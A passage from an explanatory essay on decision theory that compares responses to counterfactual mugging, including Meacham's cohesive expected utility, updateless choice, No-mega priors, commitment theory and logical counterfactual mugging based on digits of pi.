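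Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had argued that the theory is not at fault, because Eve's trouble is that she cannot bind herself to stop, and the theory would recommend doing so if she could. Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, and her success there does not excuse bad advice in this one. Defenders of CDT could make the same excuse for its verdict on Omega, since CDT would recommend signing a contract to pay if the person heard of the game in time. Meacham's reply undermines that excuse, but someone who thinks refusing is right does not need the excuse. They can also use a similar reply against anyone who defends paying by pointing to the contract.

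Meacham then describes a rule that avoids Eve's disaster without binding. It tells an agent to do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do. A comprehensive strategy, CS, assigns an act to every decision problem, and its "cohesive expected utility" is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(*w* : CS) × iu(*w*),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds *w*. Here iu(*w*) is how much the agent initially values *w*, and ic(*w* : CS) is her initial credence in *w* on the supposition that she follows the strategy. The notation leaves room for evidential and causal versions. If the initial credences take Omega's game as given and give heads a probability of one half, the strategy of paying comes out $4,950 ahead.

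Unlike McClennen's resolute choice, this rule does not require the agent to have planned or foreseen anything, which suits Nesov's person, who had done neither. But one could object that it is reasonable to act on what one believes now, not on what one believed at first. Meacham answers that if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility by one's present credences, the objection assumes that standard theory is right. If the critic is asking why anyone should accept the new rule instead, the answer is that we should accept it to the extent that its advice is intuitively correct. This answer supports the rule in Eve's case, where almost everyone agrees that she goes wrong, but much less in Omega's, where many people's intuition is to refuse.

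Meacham admits that the rule has odd results in other cases. An alcoholic likes the atmosphere at the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best overall strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go, even though she expects to drink once she is there.

### Imagining that one saw something else

*Embedded Agency* distinguishes action counterfactuals, in which a person imagines doing something else, from observation counterfactuals, in which they imagine having observed different facts. Principle F applies to action counterfactuals and excludes observation counterfactuals from the comparison of options, but updateless choice needs both.

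The High and Low card game in *Embedded Agency* shows what the second kind adds. Alice's card is either High or Low, and she can show it or hide it in each case, so she has four policies. She loses p² dollars, where p is the probability Bob assigns to the card being High.

| Policy | Loss with Low | Loss with High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide both cards | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| Show only Low | 0 | $1 | 50 cents |
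| Show only High | 0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Show both cards | 0 | $1 | 50 cents |

The last three policies give the same results because, under each one, Bob learns which card she has. If she shows only High, for example, he infers that any hidden card is Low.

Alice also loses more by showing Low some of the time than by never showing it. Suppose she always hides High but shows Low with probability *s*. When she hides a card, Bob's probability that it is High is 1/(2 − *s*), and her average loss is 1/(2(2 − *s*)) dollars. That is 25 cents if she never shows Low, about 33 cents if she shows it half the time and 50 cents if she always does.

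Now Alice looks at her card and sees Low. In an action counterfactual, she imagines showing it, in which case she loses nothing, and hiding it, in which case she loses something unless Bob is certain that any hidden card is Low. Hiding is never better than showing in this comparison, even if she lets Bob's opinion of her vary with her choice. She can find a reason to hide the Low card only by imagining that she had seen High. If she is the sort of person who shows Low cards, hiding a High card would reveal that it is High.

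The game makes updateless choice look less strange. A spokesperson who refuses to comment only when there is something to hide gives that away by refusing, so it makes sense to refuse every time. According to the LessWrong page on counterfactual mugging, Scott Garrabrant, who devised the game, prefers it because Omega seems to be trying to trick you, while Alice creates her own dilemma by wanting to keep a secret. But real spokespeople face the same journalists repeatedly, which gives them an ordinary reason to be consistent. Alice plays only once, and if she holds Low and hides it, she pays 25 cents even though she has no secret to protect.

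### Who receives the benefit?

Alice with a Low card is in what Demski calls a mixed-upside case, like the person who has seen tails, because only a version of her who drew High would benefit. Demski's example of an all-upside case, in *Two Types of Updatelessness*, is a puzzle in which an agent can simulate the predictor forecasting its behavior. If the agent works out the forecast and then treats it as settled, it will choose in a way the predictor could foresee and do worse as a result. The LessWrong page also classes Newcomb's problem as all-upside, along with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which the traveller who pays in town is the one who benefits.

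A commenter on Demski's post objected that other possible selves receive the gains in both kinds of case, and that the cases differ in whether the agent's present situation could still have arisen if they chose otherwise. The person Omega asks is there whether they pay or refuse, whereas a traveller who refused to pay a driver who predicts perfectly would never have reached town. Demski agreed that updateless choice can rule out possible worlds, which is definitely an improvement in all-upside cases but a gamble in mixed-upside ones. This distinction is close to the one the repaired principle draws.

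The distinction is less clear when the driver can make mistakes, because a traveller who pays once in town gives up money that a refuser rescued by mistake would have kept. Still, most of the benefit goes to travellers who are actually rescued, whereas nobody who has seen tails receives any of Omega's $10,000.

### No-mega and the choice of a prior

Whether the gamble in a mixed-upside case is worth taking depends on the probabilities the agent starts with. Caspian's *The counterfactual anti-mugging* makes this clear with No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose you are about to open a box that contains No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. If Omega emerges, it tosses its coin and plays the usual game.

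A payer can expect $4,950 × (1 − *p*), because No-mega gives them nothing. A refuser can expect $10,000 × *p*. Paying is therefore the better policy only if

*p* < 4,950/14,950 ≈ 0.33.

The threshold would stay just below one third even if Omega asked for only one cent, because Omega rewards payers only when the coin lands heads, while No-mega rewards refusers every time.

An updateless agent cannot dismiss No-mega simply because Omega has now appeared. It ignores the coin landing tails because it observed that, and it also observed Omega coming out of the box. One participant in the discussion argued that this creates a dilemma. No-mega counts if you reason from before you knew which being you would meet, but if you use everything you know now, the coin has landed tails and paying loses $100. Nesov's calculation does neither, because it includes the fact that Omega is playing but leaves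 out how the coin landed.

The participant had mistakenly assumed that a person's response to Omega could matter only in worlds where Omega exists, and later withdrew the objection. No-mega rewards people for how they would respond to Omega, so that response can also matter in worlds without Omega. But correcting the mistake makes the choice of standpoint more important. Nesov answers that he would commit to paying only in the exact situation he described, but this does not avoid the problem either, because No-mega punishes exactly that commitment.

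Although both beings are wildly improbable, whether to pay depends only on their relative likelihood. Let *o* be the initial probability of meeting Omega and *n* the initial probability of meeting No-mega. Paying is the better policy if $4,950 × *o* is greater than $10,000 × *n*, so Omega has to be slightly more than twice as likely as No-mega. If the two are equally likely, as one commenter suggested, an updateless agent should refuse Omega. The same commenter also imagined a MetaOmega, which gives $10,000 to anyone No-mega would not reward. If MetaOmega is as likely as No-mega, the two cancel out and the agent should pay Omega. The answer thus depends, uncomfortably, on how one compares the chances of beings that nobody has ever met.

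Meacham's formula uses initial credences, which can be defined in several ways. He finds it arbitrary to use the first credences the agent ever had, since one could equally use the last. He prefers the credences the agent ought to have with no evidence, and also mentions those of an ideal person in the agent's situation. Philosophers disagree about whether only one set of credences is reasonable without evidence. If several are, two people who know exactly the same things about Omega might reasonably give different answers.

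Forgetting more is not always safer, either. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) begins with a series of muggings that all use the same coin toss. Suppose the coin has landed tails and Omega keeps asking for another $100, having promised a separate $10,000 on heads for each payment. Before the toss, every payment was worth $4,950 on average, so an agent that never updates on the coin keeps paying. After 100 requests it has lost $10,000, and it can be certain that the next payment will bring nothing. With a fresh toss each time, its wins would soon have covered its losses, but with a single toss the whole series amounts to one very large bet that the agent has already lost.

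An agent may also meet a possibility that it had never considered and so had never assigned a probability. *Embedded Agency* raised this as a difficulty for UDT, and *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that the agent should then form a new prior, or set of starting probabilities, that covers the possibility. This is different from updating on evidence. A person who had never imagined anything like Omega could ask what odds they would have given to heads if they had thought of the game, and pay on that basis. But someone who controls which possibilities an agent hears about, and when, might exploit an agent that forms new priors in this way. The post shows formally that when agents can become aware of new possibilities, no agent can always both choose the policy that is best in advance and avoid exploitation.

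Demski nonetheless defends the open-minded approach, but new variants of No-mega keep appearing. For example, a comment under *In defense of open-minded UDT* considers lizards that reward only those who always reject muggings in all other worlds.

### Paying as a commitment

In a recent defence, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied tries to avoid the question of whether paying is rational. He asks readers to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. He thinks everyone has reason to do this at once, before meeting any predictor. Decision theory would then be about which choices are rational, and commitment theory about how to make our future selves choose irrationally when that benefits us.

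By causal standards, such a commitment cannot affect predictions that someone has already made, which was also the problem with the stolen code. Schmied replies that people can mostly ignore this problem, since nobody has been predicting them accurately enough for it to matter. That is plausible for humans, but the reply does not cover Omega, which by definition predicts people accurately enough.

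Schmied also argues that using CDT to evaluate one's whole character or general rules, instead of single acts, is not enough. Nesov made the coin deterministic, so heads was never going to happen. Once a person knows this, an updateful theory ignores heads even when evaluating characters. Someone who had not already formed the right disposition would still refuse to pay. This agrees with the table of acts and rules above, where changing what one evaluates makes no difference as long as one takes tails as given.

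A drawback of this defence is that it allows the refuser to say that refusing is the rational choice on tails, and that a payer is being loyal to a past self. A reply to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* rejects this trade-off, because the replier thinks that settling what "rational" means is more important than making the advice easier to accept. Schmied does not regard the commitment framing as the final answer either. The introduction to *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the series that includes the essay, promises to argue that the full theory needs metaphysical commitments and that those commitments are true. A refuser who does not share them can still make the great commitment today for its future benefits, but has no reason yet to think that it covers a coin that landed yesterday.

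The table below compares the three approaches for someone who wants only money and their own survival, assuming that the driver and Omega never make mistakes. "Linked" means that the person would give the same answer whether the coin lands heads or tails, and takes this into account when choosing.

| Problem | Principle F | Repaired principle | Updateless choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
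| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in town | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Two-sided offer, answers linked | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Two-sided offer, answers independent | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

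## What if the coin is replaced by a fact of arithmetic?

An updateless agent that has seen tails still pays Omega because heads was just as likely before the toss. Later in 2009, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* described a version in which the case where Omega pays out was never possible. Omega looks up the 10,000th decimal digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. It tells the person that the digit is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to anyone who would pay on learning that it was even. To someone who has not worked out the digit, odd and even seem equally likely, so a policy of paying still looks worth $4,950 on average.

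This problem, known as logical counterfactual mugging, strengthens the case for refusing. Defenders of paying in the ordinary coin case ask the person to weigh a situation that merely did not happen. An odd 10,000th digit would contradict the definition of pi, so no possible world contains a self who would collect the $10,000. If a person should hold any known fact fixed when comparing options, it is surely one whose denial is a contradiction.

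Leong has questioned how much the two cases differ. In a deterministic universe, the coin could not have landed heads either, given the past and the laws of nature. But before the toss, we can describe a complete and consistent world that fits everything we know and in which the coin lands heads. We can't describe such a world in which the digit is odd. Leong says we fail to spot the contradiction with the coin because we lack information, and with the digit because we lack computing power.

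The repaired principle, which lets known facts vary only if they depend on the choice, also implies that the person should refuse. The digit does not depend on the choice, because calculating pi never involves running anyone's decision procedure, so it must stay fixed. The person's choice may depend on the digit, since they can calculate it and act on the result, but this does not let the digit vary. Omega's forecast can vary because it depends on the choice, but Omega pays nothing when the digit is even, whatever the forecast.

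### Planning for an impossible case

Nesov wanted to overturn the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a logical truth could not have been different. The next digit, the 10,001st, is 5, but someone who has not calculated it needs a plan for both an odd and an even digit. They will never use the plan for an even digit, yet Omega gives them $10,000 only if that plan is to pay. A plan for an impossible case can therefore earn money, and it is worth making as long as one cannot tell which case is impossible.

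A person might try to avoid the cost by resolving to calculate the digit and hand over $100 only if it is odd. If Omega predicted what they would do with the actual 10,001st digit, it would predict payment. Nesov's Omega instead takes the person's program, finds the step that tests whether the digit is odd, and replaces its result with "no". The altered program keeps the money, so the person gets no reward. A reply under the post adds that this change involves no contradiction, because the altered program is just a different ordinary program.

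The difficulty is knowing which steps to alter. One commenter asked what Omega would do if the offer depended on whether 1 is even. The reply was that altering the right steps would be much harder, but not different in kind, because so much of a person's thinking relies on this fact. But the commenter thought there was no objective answer to what someone would do if 1 were even, and that the forecast would depend on how Omega happened to be programmed. It is clearer to ask what someone would do if *told* that a digit was even, since Omega can run their procedure on that message.

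*Doubts about Updatelessness* describes two agents that can both work out that the relevant digit is odd. Omega's surgery changes the first agent's calculations but misses the second's, which are written more obscurely. The first agent now concludes that the digit is even and refuses to pay. The second still concludes that it is odd, realises that it must be inside Omega's forecast, and pays because it loses no real money. Omega then rewards only the second agent, although the two differ only in how they do arithmetic. The post concludes that the problem is unfair, and that it has more to do with controlling the predictor's calculation than with caring about impossible worlds. This objection seems right for agents that can calculate the digit, but it is less damaging when the digit is too hard for them to calculate.

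Another proposal, made in the comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, would have Omega predict payment if the proof from "the digit is even" to "the agent pays" is much shorter than the proof to "the agent refuses". But if there is a short proof that the digit is odd, assuming it is even quickly leads to a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, so both conclusions would have short proofs. An agent with a complicated decision procedure could then lose the reward because the digit was easy to calculate.

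Surgery also gives the person a reason to doubt a result of "even", since Omega might have altered their calculation. A commenter under *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* made a similar suggestion about the twentieth digit of pi, that the person could pay because they might have miscalculated, without treating any impossible world as real. Like the earlier argument that the person might be a simulation, this avoids Principle F because, on this view, the person does not know the fact in question.

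### The same offer for odd and even

Leong's two-sided version uses messages instead of surgery. Omega tells the person the digit and, whether it is odd or even, asks for $100. Omega then pays $10,000 if the person's procedure would pay in response to a message giving the opposite parity. As with the coin, always paying brings $9,900 and never paying brings nothing. The setup works even if the opposite parity is impossible, because a procedure can respond to a false message.

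Leong took this as a reason to pay in the one-sided version too. But, as with the two-sided coin, an EDT agent that believes its two answers are sufficiently correlated also collects $9,900 while treating the digit as known, and it can still refuse to pay in the one-sided version.

The digit has to be too hard for the person to calculate. Otherwise they could pay only when their own calculation contradicted the message. They would keep their $100 in reality, and Omega would still see them pay in response to the false message, so they would finish $10,000 ahead. The same trick works in the one-sided version if Omega's forecast relies on a message. The trick brings $10,000 when the digit is odd and costs nothing when the digit is even, so it beats always paying.

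One commenter suggested returning to Alice's High and Low card game, where nobody has to define what Omega predicts. Suppose a pseudorandom number generator deals the card, and neither player can work out its output. If Alice has a Low card, the generator's starting value and arithmetic made a High card impossible. Her best policy is still to hide her card whether it is High or Low. This only requires that Bob be unable to calculate the card, not that he imagine different arithmetic. The example supports Nesov's view that the two kinds of coin are alike when one is choosing a policy, though Alice still has the same reason to show a Low card once she has seen it.

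### What counts as "before"?

Before a coin lands, what people know leaves both results open. The definition of pi, however, settles every digit from the start. Ordinary probability theory gives a probability of 1 to anything that follows from what is certain, so a person who is certain of arithmetic should already be certain that the 10,000th digit is even, whether or not they have calculated it. If *p* is the starting probability that the digit is odd, a policy of paying is worth

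$10,000 × *p* − $100 × (1 − *p*).

For a perfect reasoner, *p* is zero and paying is worth −$100. Even an updateless agent therefore refuses if its starting probabilities already reflect everything that follows from what it knows. It pays only if its starting probabilities come from before it did the calculation. It need not be completely ignorant at that point, since paying is better whenever *p* is above about 1%.

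*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives a reason to use such a starting point. Suppose an AI cannot calculate the digit but can write a program that has enough computing power to do so. The program will deal with Omega, and the AI will keep whatever the program wins. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that thinks the two equally likely will write a program that pays, even if the digit will be as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4.

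According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), a "stupid" agent that cannot calculate the digit should pay and a "smart" one that finds it obvious should refuse, yet a stupid agent would build a smart one that pays. The last point is the argument from commitment again, with the same limit, because the person Omega asks was not built with this offer in mind.

An agent also can't simply refuse to calculate. Suppose someone offers it the same bet with no prediction involved. The table shows what two policies are worth to an agent that starts with even odds, assuming that Omega alters any calculation of the digit.

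| Policy | Direct bet | Logical mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or pay without using the digit | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Calculate the digit, then refuse if it is even | $5,000 | $0 |

In the workshop's solution, the agent chooses which program to run next instead of choosing an answer directly. For the direct bet, it can pick a program that calculates the digit, and for the mugging, one that ignores it. To compare programs, the agent spreads its starting probabilities over several theories, such as ordinary arithmetic plus the claim that the digit is even, and ordinary arithmetic plus the claim that it is odd. One of these two theories must be inconsistent. The agent then samples valid proofs about how much each program would earn, with probabilities that depend on the proofs' length. This lets it compare the programs without first discovering which theory is inconsistent.

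A commenter on the earlier post argued against treating calculations like observations. On this view, an updateless agent learns from an observation where it is among a fixed set of possible worlds, but it can learn from a calculation what those worlds are like, or that one of them does not exist. Calculating may therefore change the value of the agent's whole plan. The commenter did not know how to balance the evaluations made before and after the calculation, but leaned towards refusing to pay.

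### How much should the agent forget?

A logical inductor works like a market in which computer programs trade shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. The inductor sets prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A share in "the 10,000th digit is odd" should cost about 50 cents until traders can predict the digit, after which its price falls towards zero.

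In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski considers an agent that will run this market for *n* steps but chooses its policy from the prices after *f*(*n*) steps, where *f*(*n*) is much smaller than *n*. The policy can use the later prices when it acts. In logical counterfactual mugging, the agent pays if the market can't yet work out the digit at the early stage. With Nesov's amounts, it pays as long as "odd" costs more than about one cent at that stage.

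But the method doesn't specify which early stage to use. With an earlier stage, the agent will pay on easier digits, but it will also have to take what Demski calls "crazier possibilities" seriously and will take longer to settle on reasonable policies. At a very early stage, the market may not have learned simple arithmetic. Demski sees this as a trade-off and thinks no stage is uniquely correct.

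In the debate with Leong, Demski said that it seemed sensible to refuse a mugging based on the first digit of pi. Omega would ask for money because that digit, 3, is odd, and would say that it would have given a reward if the digit had been even. Few adults can remember not knowing that the digit is 3. The argument about writing a program supports paying even here, because a maker that didn't know the digit would want its program to pay. For less familiar digits, the answer depends on the reasoner as well as the digit. Most people don't know the twentieth digit, but some have memorised it, so two people who hear the same offer could reasonably respond differently.

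Another approach is to average over many digits. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* compares two ways of using a logical inductor. An agent that acts on its best current estimate of its reward treats the digit as settled and refuses to pay. An agent that looks for the policy with the highest average reward over all rounds so far pays, because some rounds use odd digits. Nesov had similarly suggested treating the digit's position as random. Averaging removes the need to imagine different arithmetic, but it requires deciding which digits belong in the series. Payers do well if the series includes all digits, but they lose $100 every time if it includes only even ones.

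The repeated muggings in *In defense of open-minded UDT* can also be based on a single digit of pi, and Demski suggests that this may unsettle even readers who would keep paying over a single coin toss. Demski considers a remedy called "eventual learning", which lets an agent ignore a fact for a while but requires it to take every fact into account eventually. Such an agent could pay at first and later stop, but Demski again leaves open how long it should wait.

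### Seeing a fact and working it out

The full theory in *Operationalizing FDT* never updates on observations, so an agent that follows it pays when the coin is ordinary. But the agent does update, at least to some extent, on logical arguments. If it has worked out that the digit is even, it values paying at −$100 and refuses. Forgetting downstream facts does not help, because the digit is not downstream. To pay, the agent would need a separate commitment to act as if it had not worked out the digit's parity. Hebbar admits that this need may make the theory less appealing.

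This position has a practical advantage, because an agent that always uses the results of its own reasoning has no incentive to avoid thinking clearly. The agent would lose money if arithmetic muggings were common, but if it expected one, it could commit itself to paying or build a program that pays, as long as it did so before working out the digit.

It is unclear whether the distinction between observations and logical arguments can justify different decisions. An agent that reads the digit from a calculator makes an observation, but one that does the same sum internally follows a logical argument. Taken literally, the theory would have the agent pay in the first case and refuse in the second, although it learns the same fact in both. Hebbar calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly" and does not know whether there is a better way. The problem does not arise for Principle F, which holds a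 known fact fixed however the person came to know it.
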